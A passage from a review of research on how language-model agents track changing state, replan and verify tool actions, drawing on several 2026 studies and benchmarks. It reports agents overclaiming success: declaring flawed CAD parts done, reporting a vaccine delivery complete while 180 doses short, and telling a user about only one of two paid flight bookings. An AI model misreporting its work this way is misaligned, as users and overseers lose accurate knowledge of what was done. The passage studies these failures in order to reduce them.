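and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 50%. The belief depends only on the difference between the counts, so the agent can keep that number and forget the individual sounds. An agent that has heard ten sounds from the left and eight from the right is exactly as sure as one that has heard two from the left and none from the right.

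When the game repeats indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five. The accuracy of the signal and the penalty for a mistake determine how much the agent checks before it acts, so it needs no separate rule about checking.

### The folder again

Suppose an agent has just tried to create the archive folder and is 95% sure that it worked.

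| What the agent sees | Chance if the folder exists | Chance if it is missing | Belief that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 95% |
| A reply that is equally likely either way | Same | Same | 95% |
| A listing without the folder | 1% | 99% | 16% |

The last figure is 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16. One informative listing turns near-certainty into serious doubt. Uninformative replies, such as the result of Gemini CLI's check of the old folder, leave the belief unchanged no matter how many the agent receives.

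A second listing without the folder would lower the belief to 0.2% if its errors were independent of the first one's, but they often aren't. If the tool cuts off long listings, it will probably cut off the second at the same place, and an agent that counts both as separate evidence will become far too confident that the folder is missing.

The prediction step matters when other people use the same files. If the agent is 99% sure that the March file is in the inbox, and there is a 5% chance each hour that a colleague moves it, the agent's confidence should fall to 94% after an hour without looking. Shakey's estimate of its position error grew in much the same way.

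Under this formula, an agent that starts 100% certain the folder exists stays 100% certain after seeing a listing without it, because the alternative starts at zero probability and multiplying zero gives zero. The agent then has to explain the listing some other way, as the Vending-Bench agents did when stock they believed had been delivered was missing.

### Giving a language model the probabilities

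*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, September 2026) moves the state estimator out of the language model. A program of under 400 lines updates the belief. At each step it gives the model the possible states and their probabilities, but not the record, and the model replies with one line naming an action. This removes a weakness of the usual loop, where two records that imply the same belief can lead to different actions because they are worded differently.

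The engine was tested with GPT-4o on the tiger problem and on a simulated network attack, where the agent has to use unreliable scans to find out which of six machines are vulnerable. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation, and another kept a summary of its belief in its own words.

| | Safe door opened | Mean return, tiger (95% interval) | Mean return, network (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
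| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 3.06 (−4.41 to 8.24) | −2.80 (−16.0 to 10.7) |
| Summary in words | 32 of 40 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | 7.87 (−5.2 to 21.1) |
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | −5.40 (−17.4 to 7.0) |

In the tiger problem, both comparison agents opened a door on their first turn every time, while the agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average. Under the theory, an agent should listen first, so this result is the best evidence for the design. The size of the gain is uncertain. The intervals overlap, and in a repeat run with the same settings, the agent with the engine opened the safe door in only 21 of 25 games. On the network task, the agent with the written summary had the highest average, but the results are too uncertain to rank the three agents.

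The written summary was also a weak baseline. In the tiger problem, the belief that the researchers extracted from it averaged 50–50, the value they assigned whenever a summary contained no usable numbers, so it may never have contained a numerical belief. They had planned to include an ordinary agent with a growing log but could not afford to run it, so the experiment leaves open whether the engine outperforms such an agent.

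It also did not test how well the engine follows a changing world. The machines in the network simulation never changed state, and the tiger moved only after the agent opened a door. Removing the prediction step made no clear difference in either task. Without the correction step, the agent opened the safe door in 1 of 25 tiger games, and in 23 it was still listening when time ran out.

### A belief graph for the kitchen

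*EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns annotated cooking videos into changing worlds in a text simulator, where an agent makes coffee, washes up or prepares food. The simulator stores the true state in a hidden graph of objects and places. The agent sees only the part of the kitchen where it is standing and keeps its belief about the world in a second graph.

The belief graph records each object's position and state, a confidence value, the source of the information and the step at which the agent last saw the object. The agent updates the graph by fixed rules. When it observes a change, it overwrites the old entry at full confidence. If an object has disappeared from view, its confidence drops but the entry stays, since the object may be somewhere else. When an action fails, the simulator reports the first precondition that was false, and the agent corrects the matching entry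 at reduced confidence. The agent goes back to check an object before relying on an entry that has gone too long without an update.

In one coffee-making run, the graph had no position for the coffee capsule. The agent tried to insert the capsule anyway, and the action failed. It then requested a description of a photograph of the storage cabinet, found the capsule there, added it to the graph and finished making the coffee.

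With the language model Qwen-Plus as planner, the agent with a belief graph completed 42 of 47 tasks. An agent without memory, which saw only its immediate surroundings, completed 32. Another agent without memory completed 44 without looking at any photographs, because the simulator described the current state to it as it worked. A simple program that filled in templates completed 43. Remembering the state of the kitchen helped only when the agent couldn't get it directly from the simulator.

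In longer sessions, where each task began with the kitchen as the previous task had left it, memory reduced image queries from 8.0 to about 3.5 per task. It did not clearly improve the success rate, which in a paired comparison was 4 percentage points lower with full memory than without, with an interval from 19 points lower to 11 points higher.

Stored beliefs can cause trouble when they disagree, as they did in one run with a kettle. The agent had carried the kettle to the sink and its belief graph was correct, but a separate store of earlier observations still listed the kettle in the upper cabinet. The agent planned from the old entry and tried to take the kettle out of the cabinet. The error message gave the true location, so the agent recovered at once. An agent that stores beliefs in two places has to keep both up to date, much as Grigorev had to keep track of two Terraform state files.

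### Supplying the states and probabilities

Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world. Benchmarks come with such a model, but someone would have to write one for a real file server. Few tools come with a figure for how often they falsely report success, and an agent that uses the wrong figure will form the wrong belief. The proofs in *Belief-State Engine* hold only if the supplied probabilities are right.

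The list of states has to be complete too. If it allows a file to be only in the inbox or in the archive, the two probabilities will still add up to 100% after a colleague renames the file. The engine catches only some of these errors. It flags an event for a person to review when the model gives the reply zero probability, but not when the reply is merely very unlikely.

The set of possible states can also become very large. Six machines that are each vulnerable or secure make 64 states, but 40 files that are each in one of two folders make more than a trillion. An agent can approximate the full set by following a random sample of the possible states. It can also track only the facts that the remaining steps need, as Shakey's kernels suggest. In the folder example, the kernel before the deletion covers only three files, which makes eight states.

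The belief graph in *EGO2WORLD* avoids most of this work. It assigns confidence values by rule, for example 0.85 to any object an image model reports in a photograph. Cheng and colleagues checked that figure against human judgments on 50 images. The values help the agent choose between entries, but they don't combine like probabilities, so a second independent sighting of an object doesn't raise its confidence value.

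### The file-lock experiment

All of these designs assume that an agent with a correct belief will act on it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this assumption in *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026), using a task very close to the folder example. Three log files and a report are each in one of two folders, and each is locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns to archive every unlocked log file without ever touching a locked one, and it must leave the report locked at the end.

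The opening message shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out exactly which files are locked by keeping track of the changes.

The experiment used two small models from one developer, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or give the command directly. The main measure was how often attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. Without reasoning, the rate was 22.8% for Qwen3-8B and 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning at every step, it fell to 1.9% and 4.8%, even when the harness deleted the reasoning before the next turn. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B by another half a percentage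 point, which could be chance.

Old notes could do harm. In 75 cases, the background job locked a file after the agent had correctly written that it was unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 10 of these cases when the harness had removed its notes and in 31 when the harness had kept them. With the notes kept, fresh reasoning reduced the number of errors from 31 to 21. Most of the remaining errors seemed to come from mixing up repeated announcements about the same file, since numbering the announcements halved these errors in a later rerun.

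The most direct evidence on explicit beliefs comes from Mouseli and Moayedi, who took 400 saved prompts for each model and had the model complete them with different text placed just before the command. One version included an accurate table of every file's lock and location.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
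| Accurate state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Each attempt was safer with the table, but the models made more attempts. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked file locks 18 times, compared with 155 without it. It issued 148 move commands instead of 79, and its total violations rose. The model answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked about the locks, yet it went on to move files that the table listed as locked.

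Most of Qwen3-8B's mistakes came from failing to apply the rule to information it already had, rather than from losing track. In the full runs without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and whose lock had not switched since. Serval's reminder worked on the same model, also without reasoning, perhaps because the model only had to add 1 to the last count to get the next. With a table of locks, the model still has to decide which command the rule allows.

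That decision appears to come from the reasoning. Qwen3-8B tried to move a locked file in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for a version of the history in which the file was unlocked, but never when it used its own reasoning. Changing only the reasoning's statements about the lock almost never changed whether the model tried to move the file. The command depended more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts stated earlier.

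This is a warning for designs like the Belief-State Engine, which also give the model a state and ask for an immediate action. It doesn't show that state tables are useless, because none of the versions combined the table with reasoning, which is how a developer would probably use one. A harness with an accurate table could also refuse any command on a locked file, as PLANEX would have done, without depending on the model to read the table.

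Model size also matters. In further tests, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 percentage points at 8 billion parameters but by 11.5 at 14 billion, so the effect may be smaller still in the leading models. Keeping reasoning from earlier turns may help more in long jobs. When the researchers doubled the episodes to sixteen turns, keeping it reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. The prompt in that test still contained every event, whereas an agent with a condensed record may have only its notes.

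### How transformers track state internally

A language model can also track a situation without writing anything down. In 2023, Kim and Schuster tested whether models could follow objects through a series of operations described in text. The same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on the moves of a board game carried information about the board in its activations, the numbers passed between its layers.

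To find the method behind this ability, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to predict where each object ends up after a series of rearrangements, as in a game with three cups. The models learned one of two methods, both different from the obvious one of following the cups one swap at a time, as the belief update would.

In the first method, the model combines each pair of neighboring rearrangements into one, then does the same with the results. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, so three rounds are enough. The second method starts by counting the swaps. Every swap of two cups changes the arrangement from even to odd or back, so the count rules out three of the six possible arrangements. The model then combines the rearrangements to choose among the remaining three.

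A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next word. Written reasoning allows more steps because each new word starts another pass through the layers. In theory, this is one reason reasoning just before a command could help with a long chain of lock changes.

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked their models whether a file was locked, without letting them reason. They compared the probabilities of the two answers and scored the result on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on locks that had not changed since the prompt last stated their value, but 0.28 when the stated value was out of date. A score that far below chance means the model tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised its score on outdated values to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on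 outdated values with or without reasoning.

Reading the activations directly worked little better. Simple classifiers trained on Qwen3-8B's activations identified which files were locked with 79% accuracy, averaged over locked and unlocked files, but a classifier that saw only which words appeared in the prompt reached 77%.

Even a correct readout of an agent's belief may not reveal what the agent will do. The researchers took two versions of a history that differed in one lock and transferred activations from one to the other. The agent's answer to a question about the lock depended mainly on activations at the words of the question, while its choice of command depended more on activations at earlier parts of the history. If a harness asks an agent what it believes, the answer may therefore not match the agent's next command.

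## When the world changes during the task: STT-Arena and the choice to replan

In the file-lock experiment, a message announced every change to a lock. In ordinary use, an agent may have to discover a change itself, work out what it means for the task and decide whether to keep its plan. *STT-Arena*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests this with 227 simulated jobs in which something changes partway through and the obvious plan stops working.

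### How the tasks work

In one sample job, the agent has to ship insulin from a distribution hub to a clinic. It can create a shipment, assign it to a vehicle, set a route and look up the clinic's opening hours. Once the vehicle is on the road, an emergency order shortens the clinic's hours and moves the delivery deadline from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent can find this out by looking up the hours. To recover, it has to cancel the first delivery and send the insulin on a faster vehicle by a direct route.

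Every such change has a trigger with a condition and an effect. The condition depends on the simulation's state and on the time or place. As soon as the condition is met, the simulator applies the effect, which alters the state or removes a tool.

The language model Qwen-3.5-397B wrote the simulations, the triggers and the checks that grade the final state. One agent then made a plan that assumed nothing would change, and another ran it to confirm that the trigger fired and the plan failed. Three people reviewed the tasks that passed.

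Easy tasks need at most one corrective action, medium tasks need two or three new steps, and hard tasks need a new plan for the whole job. In another 30 tasks, no solution remains after the change, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user. The researchers tested 20 existing models three times on every task.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
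| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 5.1% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date. Some failures may also be due to the tasks themselves. In the insulin example, the user's goal is delivery before 08:00, but the checklist accepts delivery any time before 10:00. STT-Arena reports no human score, so it is unclear how many of the tasks a careful person could finish.

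The changes cause some of the failures. When the researchers removed the triggers and adjusted the checklists, all four models they retested did better. More attempts also helped, but even when a task counted as solved after one success in eight tries, the best model solved fewer than half the tasks.

### Three failed runs

The researchers compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring problems. They illustrate each problem with one run but do not count how often it occurred.

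STT-Arena calls one type of failure stale-state execution, in which the agent keeps acting on an outdated picture of the world. In one example, an agent has to make sure a field's irrigation starts at 07:00 using three valves. It assumes a schedule already exists and requests "SCHED_C". The tool returns an error because there is no such schedule. The agent then guesses more than 20 other names, including "tomato_south" and "C_daily", and gets the same error each time. It never considers creating a schedule.

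This run is an odd example because nothing in it changes. The agent's belief appears to have been wrong from the start, so it would be more accurate to say that it kept an assumption despite evidence against it. The failure was also obvious, since every guess produced an error message.

Another agent, booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam, misunderstands why the booking fails. While it is working, a new rule requires passengers with the user's type of passport to hold a transit visa for Amsterdam. The booking tool rejects the passenger as "ineligible for this routing". The agent treats this as a formatting problem and tries the passenger number as "P-42" and "0042". Then it checks that the flight still has seats, concludes that the fault was temporary, and tries again. Finally it switches to a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies.

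The agent noticed every rejection and made a new plan, but the new plan had the same flaw because the agent never worked out that the rule was the obstacle. The tool's message did not mention visas, although "ineligible" strongly suggested that the passenger number was not the problem.

In the last example, an agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic by 15:00. It reserves 500 doses at the northern warehouse and dispatches a vehicle. A cooling failure then puts those doses in quarantine and cancels the trip. The agent finds 320 doses at the eastern warehouse, sends them and reports the task complete. The clinic is 180 doses short, although a southern warehouse that the agent never checked has 200.

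This agent detected the change and responded sensibly, but it treated a successful dispatch as proof that it had reached the goal. PLANEX checked whether the goal was met before every step, so it would not have stopped at 320 doses if its world model had the right number.

### A shopping cart that already had something in it

An agent can also start with a false belief because it never checks what its environment already contains. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 47 tasks in simulated apps for shopping, messaging, share trading, flights and other uses. The starting contents of each app vary, so an agent cannot know them without looking.

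Agents often assumed that an app started out empty, which Li and colleagues call "Clean-Slate" bias. In their example, a shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the items the user wants and checks out without looking at the cart, so the user also pays for the banana.

One full run shows the same mistake with more serious consequences. A user gave Gemini 3 Flash several tasks, the last being to book the cheapest economy flight from Zurich to Warsaw. The booking list already held an unpaid $940 ticket for a man named Carl Lee. The agent added a $930 ticket and checked out, and the tool reported that it had checked out "all bookings". The agent told the user only about the $930 ticket. It had also put that ticket in Lee's name because he was the only saved passenger, although the user was the one traveling.

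Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the wrong name, but their reference solution also inspects the booking list and removes the old ticket before paying. The agent never took those steps. It made 69 of the 74 required changes correctly, so this run would have looked nearly perfect if scored on partial completion.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate of the models tested, at 55.3%. Three people using the same tools and instructions succeeded 93.6% of the time. They needed about as many valid tool calls as Gemini, roughly ten per task.

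### Training a model to handle changes

*STT-Arena* tried to remove the three problems from a small model, Qwen-3-4B, by training it to imitate 2,212 edited runs on similar tasks. A language model edited the runs to remove blind retries, add a diagnosis after each unexpected change, have the agent look at the state again before continuing, and add a final check against the goal.

The figures for solvable tasks below combine their results for the easy, medium and hard levels.

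| Training | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Overall | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| Unedited runs | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.1% | 32.7 |
| Edited runs | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.1% | 15.3 |
| Edited runs, then reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% | Not given |

Training on example runs nearly doubled the model's success on solvable tasks, but the editing added almost nothing to that. Nearly all the benefit of editing came from the impossible tasks, which the model more often identified as impossible. Editing also halved the number of tool calls, a useful reduction in wasted effort.

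The training tasks came from the same process as the test tasks, so the model may also have learned what sort of change to expect. The trained model beat several much larger frontier models but scored below all five large closed models in the test, although the paper's abstract states that it outperforms frontier models.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

An agent has to reconsider its plan to catch changes, but it will get little done if it does so constantly. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes.

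Kinny and Georgeff compared the scores of "bold" agents, which finished their whole plan before reconsidering, and "cautious" agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Planning took time, and the world kept changing while an agent planned. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent.

Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agents spent time on decisions that made no difference. The bold agents did worse when the world changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

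A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an agent checks its plan every *k* steps, and each check costs as much as *c* ordinary steps. At each step there is a small chance *q* that a change makes the plan useless. The change then goes unnoticed for about *k*/2 steps on average, and each of those steps does damage worth *w* ordinary steps. The average cost per step is

*c*/*k* + *qwk*/2

which is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/*qw*).

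| Chance of a change per step | Damage per wrong step | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 14 steps |
| 10% | 1 | 4 to 5 steps |
| 1% | 100 | 1 to 2 steps |

With *c* = 1, an agent in a slowly changing world should check about every 14 steps if a mistake only wastes time. If each wrong step does a hundred times more damage, the agent should check before nearly every step, even though the world changes no faster.

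Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it can't know in advance when that will happen. It can instead use a quick test to decide whether to reconsider. PLANEX called the planner only when no kernel held, and the kitchen agent in *EGO2WORLD* looked at objects again after too long without seeing them.

A language agent is cautious by this definition because it decides what to do next after every tool reply. The irrigation agent had more than 20 chances to reconsider, but it started from the same false assumption each time. Checking more often would not have helped unless it had also looked at something different.

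### A new plan or a repaired one

Once an agent knows that its plan has failed, it can make a new plan from scratch or change as little of the old one as possible. If the vaccine agent had noticed the missing 180 doses, it could have repaired its plan by leaving the eastern vehicle on the road and sending a second one from the southern warehouse. If it had planned from scratch instead, it might have needlessly recalled the first vehicle.

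Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argue in *Plan stability* that similarity between the old plan and the new one is valuable in itself. One simple way to measure the difference is to count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Similarity matters most when other people have already acted on the old plan, for example by preparing to receive a delivery.

Fox and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planner, LPG, and compared it with replanning from scratch. Repair kept more of the original plan and could find a new one more efficiently. It is not always faster, because in the worst case repairing a plan is as hard as making a new one. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) applies the idea to planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. An outside event or another agent's action can make a later step in such a plan impossible.

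Repair also risks keeping steps that no longer work. The flight agent replaced Amsterdam with Frankfurt but kept most of its plan, including the part that the new rule had made impossible. An agent can safely keep old steps only if it knows which of their preconditions still hold.

### Where simple replanning works

Replanning from scratch can work surprisingly well. FF-Replan, a program that won an international planning competition in 2004, ignored almost all the uncertainty in the competition's problems. It turned each problem into a simpler one in which every action had a predictable result, then solved that with a fast ordinary planner called FF. It followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from the new state. It was not an official entrant in the 2006 competition, but it would have come first on those problems too.

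Replanning works when mistakes only cause delay. If a robot drops a block, it can make a new plan that starts by picking the block up. The program does not need to foresee the accident, because it can still reach the goal from any state it might end up in.

Suppose a car can take a short road or a long one. The short road has three stretches, each with a 50% chance of a puncture, and no spare tires. The long road has a spare at every stop. A planner that assumes punctures never happen will choose the short road, and the car will arrive one time in eight. Replanning after a puncture doesn't help, because no plan can get the car to its destination. The planner needed to account for punctures before the car set out.

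Planning researchers call such a state a dead end. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited. One objective in these problems is to find the plan most likely to eventually reach the goal. FF-Replan does not try to calculate this probability.

Deleting a database without a backup is a dead end of this kind, and paying for a non-refundable ticket is a smaller one. A language agent that acts first and adapts afterward therefore has the same weakness as FF-Replan. It also lacks FF-Replan's guaranteed access to the true state, which the competition simulator provided after every action, so that FF-Replan could always detect when its plan had gone wrong.

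### Do web agents gain from replanning?

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites. A model wrote a list of subgoals, such as filtering products by price, then tried to achieve each one by clicking and typing. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the subgoal had succeeded. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could continue from its last success or write a new plan, but it could replan only once.

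With this one round, the small model GPT-5 nano achieved substantially more subgoals and finished substantially more tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The new plans were less like human plans than the original ones, but the agents carried them out more successfully, probably because the agents had by then seen how the website worked.

Part of the apparent drop in plan quality may come from how the plans were compared. In one plan format, the share of human steps missing from the agent's plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after replanning. But agents were instructed to list only the remaining steps when they continued an old plan, so the comparison may have counted finished steps as missing.

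Replanning also gave the agents more chances to act, which may explain part of the gain. Aghzal and colleagues did not compare it with letting the agents continue for longer without replanning. The signal to replan was unreliable too. When the researchers checked 50 of the model's judgments about subgoals by hand, they disagreed with nine.

Better plans alone would not have solved most of the tasks. When GPT-5 nano received a plan based on human annotations, it finished only 36.4% of them. About a third of its actions left the page unchanged, and a third of the web addresses it tried to open did not exist. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 29.2% and Gemini finished 17.3%. None of these was a leading model, and stronger models may handle web pages much better.

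### Noticing the change or making the new plan?

The *STT-Arena* agents usually received some sign that their plan had failed. The irrigation and flight agents got repeated errors, and the vaccine agent saw that its first dispatch had been canceled. They went wrong in working out what the sign meant or what remained to be done. But nothing drew the ComplexMCP agents' attention to the old booking, so they had to think to look for it.

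The easy tasks in *STT-Arena* provide the best numerical evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 58% of them, even though they are designed so that the change is immediately visible and needs at most one corrective action. The difficulty of making a long new plan cannot explain those failures, though faulty tasks or ordinary execution errors may explain some.

Planning becomes a problem when the effects of a change spread. Opus's success rate fell to 24% on hard tasks. Models did fairly well when a resource had only moved, but much worse when one outage caused others or when a delay disrupted a handover between two places.

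The agents could question a simulated user, who could confirm some changes, and every model tested did worse when the researchers removed this user. The user also clarified the original request, so the result does not show how much hearing about a change helped by itself. A cleaner experiment would tell the agent exactly what had changed and let it make the new plan. Until someone runs that test, the most likely weak point is the step between noticing and planning, where the agent has to turn an error message into a correct belief about what is now true.

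## Checking that an action had its effect

An error message does not always show whether an action took effect. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $200 and the payment tool times out. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have made the payment but its reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, and if it retries after the payment went through, it pays the supplier twice.

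*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calls a tool call non-atomic when its reply can fail to match its effect. This can happen in four ways:

- The reply times out after the tool has started or finished the work.
- The change has happened, but a fresh read does not show it yet.
- The tool does only part of the job, sometimes while reporting success.
- Another program changes the data between the agent's last look and its action.

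### Verify before retrying

The paper's remedy is a wrapper around each tool, which works as follows:

1. Send the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, accept it.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait, then run a read-only check of the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition holds, report success and do not retry.
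5. If it is false, send the action again with the same key.
6. If the check cannot tell, wait and check again, and report failure when the attempts run out.

The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite on two jobs. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each job 25 times per method at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in all. At the highest level, the simulator injected timeouts with 35% probability, delayed reads with 25%, partial writes with 15% and conflicts with 10%.

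| Highest fault level | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the plain agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The success test also evidently ignored duplicates, since a fifth of the runs with the wrapper produced them and still counted as successes.

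In a separate test on the customer job, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the wrapper and 58% for plain retrying, so most of the benefit came from the check.

### When the check comes too early

A check can read stale data. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once.

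| What happened to the request | Runs in which frontier models duplicated it |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress and finished later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strongest models already checked whether a request had taken effect before retrying, so they hardly ever repeated one whose reply was lost. Weaker models repeated such requests in 18% of runs. If the original request was still in progress, however, the check found no sign of it, so the agent sent the request again and both took effect.

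Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a payment is made exactly once. If a payment request is delayed, every read returns the same result as if the request had been lost, until the delay ends. An agent that always completes the job after a lost request must resend the payment at some point. If the request was only delayed, and the delay lasts past that point, the agent still resends and pays twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few services document one.

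Idempotency keys prevent duplicate writes when the original request arrives late, because it and the retry carry the same key and only one takes effect. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

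An agent can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed three GPT-5.6 models a timeout, a valid key and an invalid key. One model, Luna, retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models chose correctly every time. A harness that attaches the key itself removes the choice. With such a harness and keys on every write, Li's agents completed 99% of runs without a duplicate.

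Better models reduce the problem without removing it. Liu and colleagues cite tests by Li in which the duplicate rate for requests still in progress was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Measuring before claiming

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, Li's agents reported the task as completed. Such claims are easiest to study where a program can measure the result exactly, as in computer-aided design. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for 13 mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Each model tried each part three times, which gave 156 attempts per set-up. The researchers counted a silent failure when the agent declared a part finished and the part was a valid solid but missed at least one requirement.

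In the single-shot set-up, the agent wrote the code once and said whether the part was done. In the second set-up, the harness built the part and returned its measurements, including the size, position and depth of every hole, but not the targets or a verdict. If the agent declared a part done in the same message as new code, the harness rejected the claim until the agent had seen the measurements for that code. A third set-up returned the same measurements but accepted claims the agent made before seeing them.

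| | Single-shot | Measurement required | Measurement optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of completion | 153 | 126 | Not given |
| Share of claims that were true | 64.1% | 96.0% | 67.6% |
| Silent failures | 22 | 5 | 14 |
| Correct parts | 100 | 121 | 100 |

Claim precision is the share of claims that are true. A user who sees only the word "done" can use it to judge how far to trust that claim. Part of the gain came from running the code, since 33 of the 55 false single-shot claims were about code that produced no valid part.

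The agents claimed fewer parts when they had to measure first, but all 30 parts they held back were wrong. Of the 126 they claimed, 121 were correct. Measuring first used about 13 times as much input text per attempt and twice as much output. A third design, in which the same model acted as planner, coder and checker, reached a similar precision of 95.5%, but it claimed only 57.1% of parts and held back 11 correct ones.

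The comparison between required and optional measurement is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference in silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and two of the four models ran the optional version three months later. The difference in claim precision is too large to be due to chance. One part, an L-shaped bracket, had an ambiguous specification, but when that part is excluded, silent failures still fall from 16 in the single-shot set-up to 2 with required measurement.

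An agent can see a measurement and still draw the wrong conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing whose hole should have run the full 30 mm but stopped at 15 mm. The agent noted in its final message that the hole was half the required length, and then declared the part done.

### Refusing an action before it runs

Some checks have to come before the action, as the Terraform deletion showed. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied checks that need no language model.

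One set of tests examined edits to program files. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 changes the wrong lines if someone has inserted a line above them. When the code had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced either found that exact text or failed with an error.

Locating an edit by exact quotation often fails when the file has changed slightly. Althoubi therefore wrote a program that also accepts a near match, but refuses the edit unless the match is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next-best candidate. It put one edit in the wrong place in 8,320 trials. But it refused many more edits than looser matching did, and correctly applied 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for looser matching. The agent can see when an edit has been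 refused, so it can reread the file and try again.

Althoubi's checker for shell commands tests whether a command's syntax is valid, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, or 7.0% when it skipped an ambiguous kind of option. A check typically took under 3 milliseconds.

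Even a 7.0% false-alarm rate is high if most commands are valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in every thousand commands the checker would catch about 19 of the 20 bad ones but also flag about 69 good ones. Althoubi's solution blocks a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, because those two checks produced no false alarms in the tests, and only warns about unknown options.

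These checks establish only that an action can run as written. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` was a valid command that should not have been run. Catching that kind of mistake requires a rule about the state of the world.

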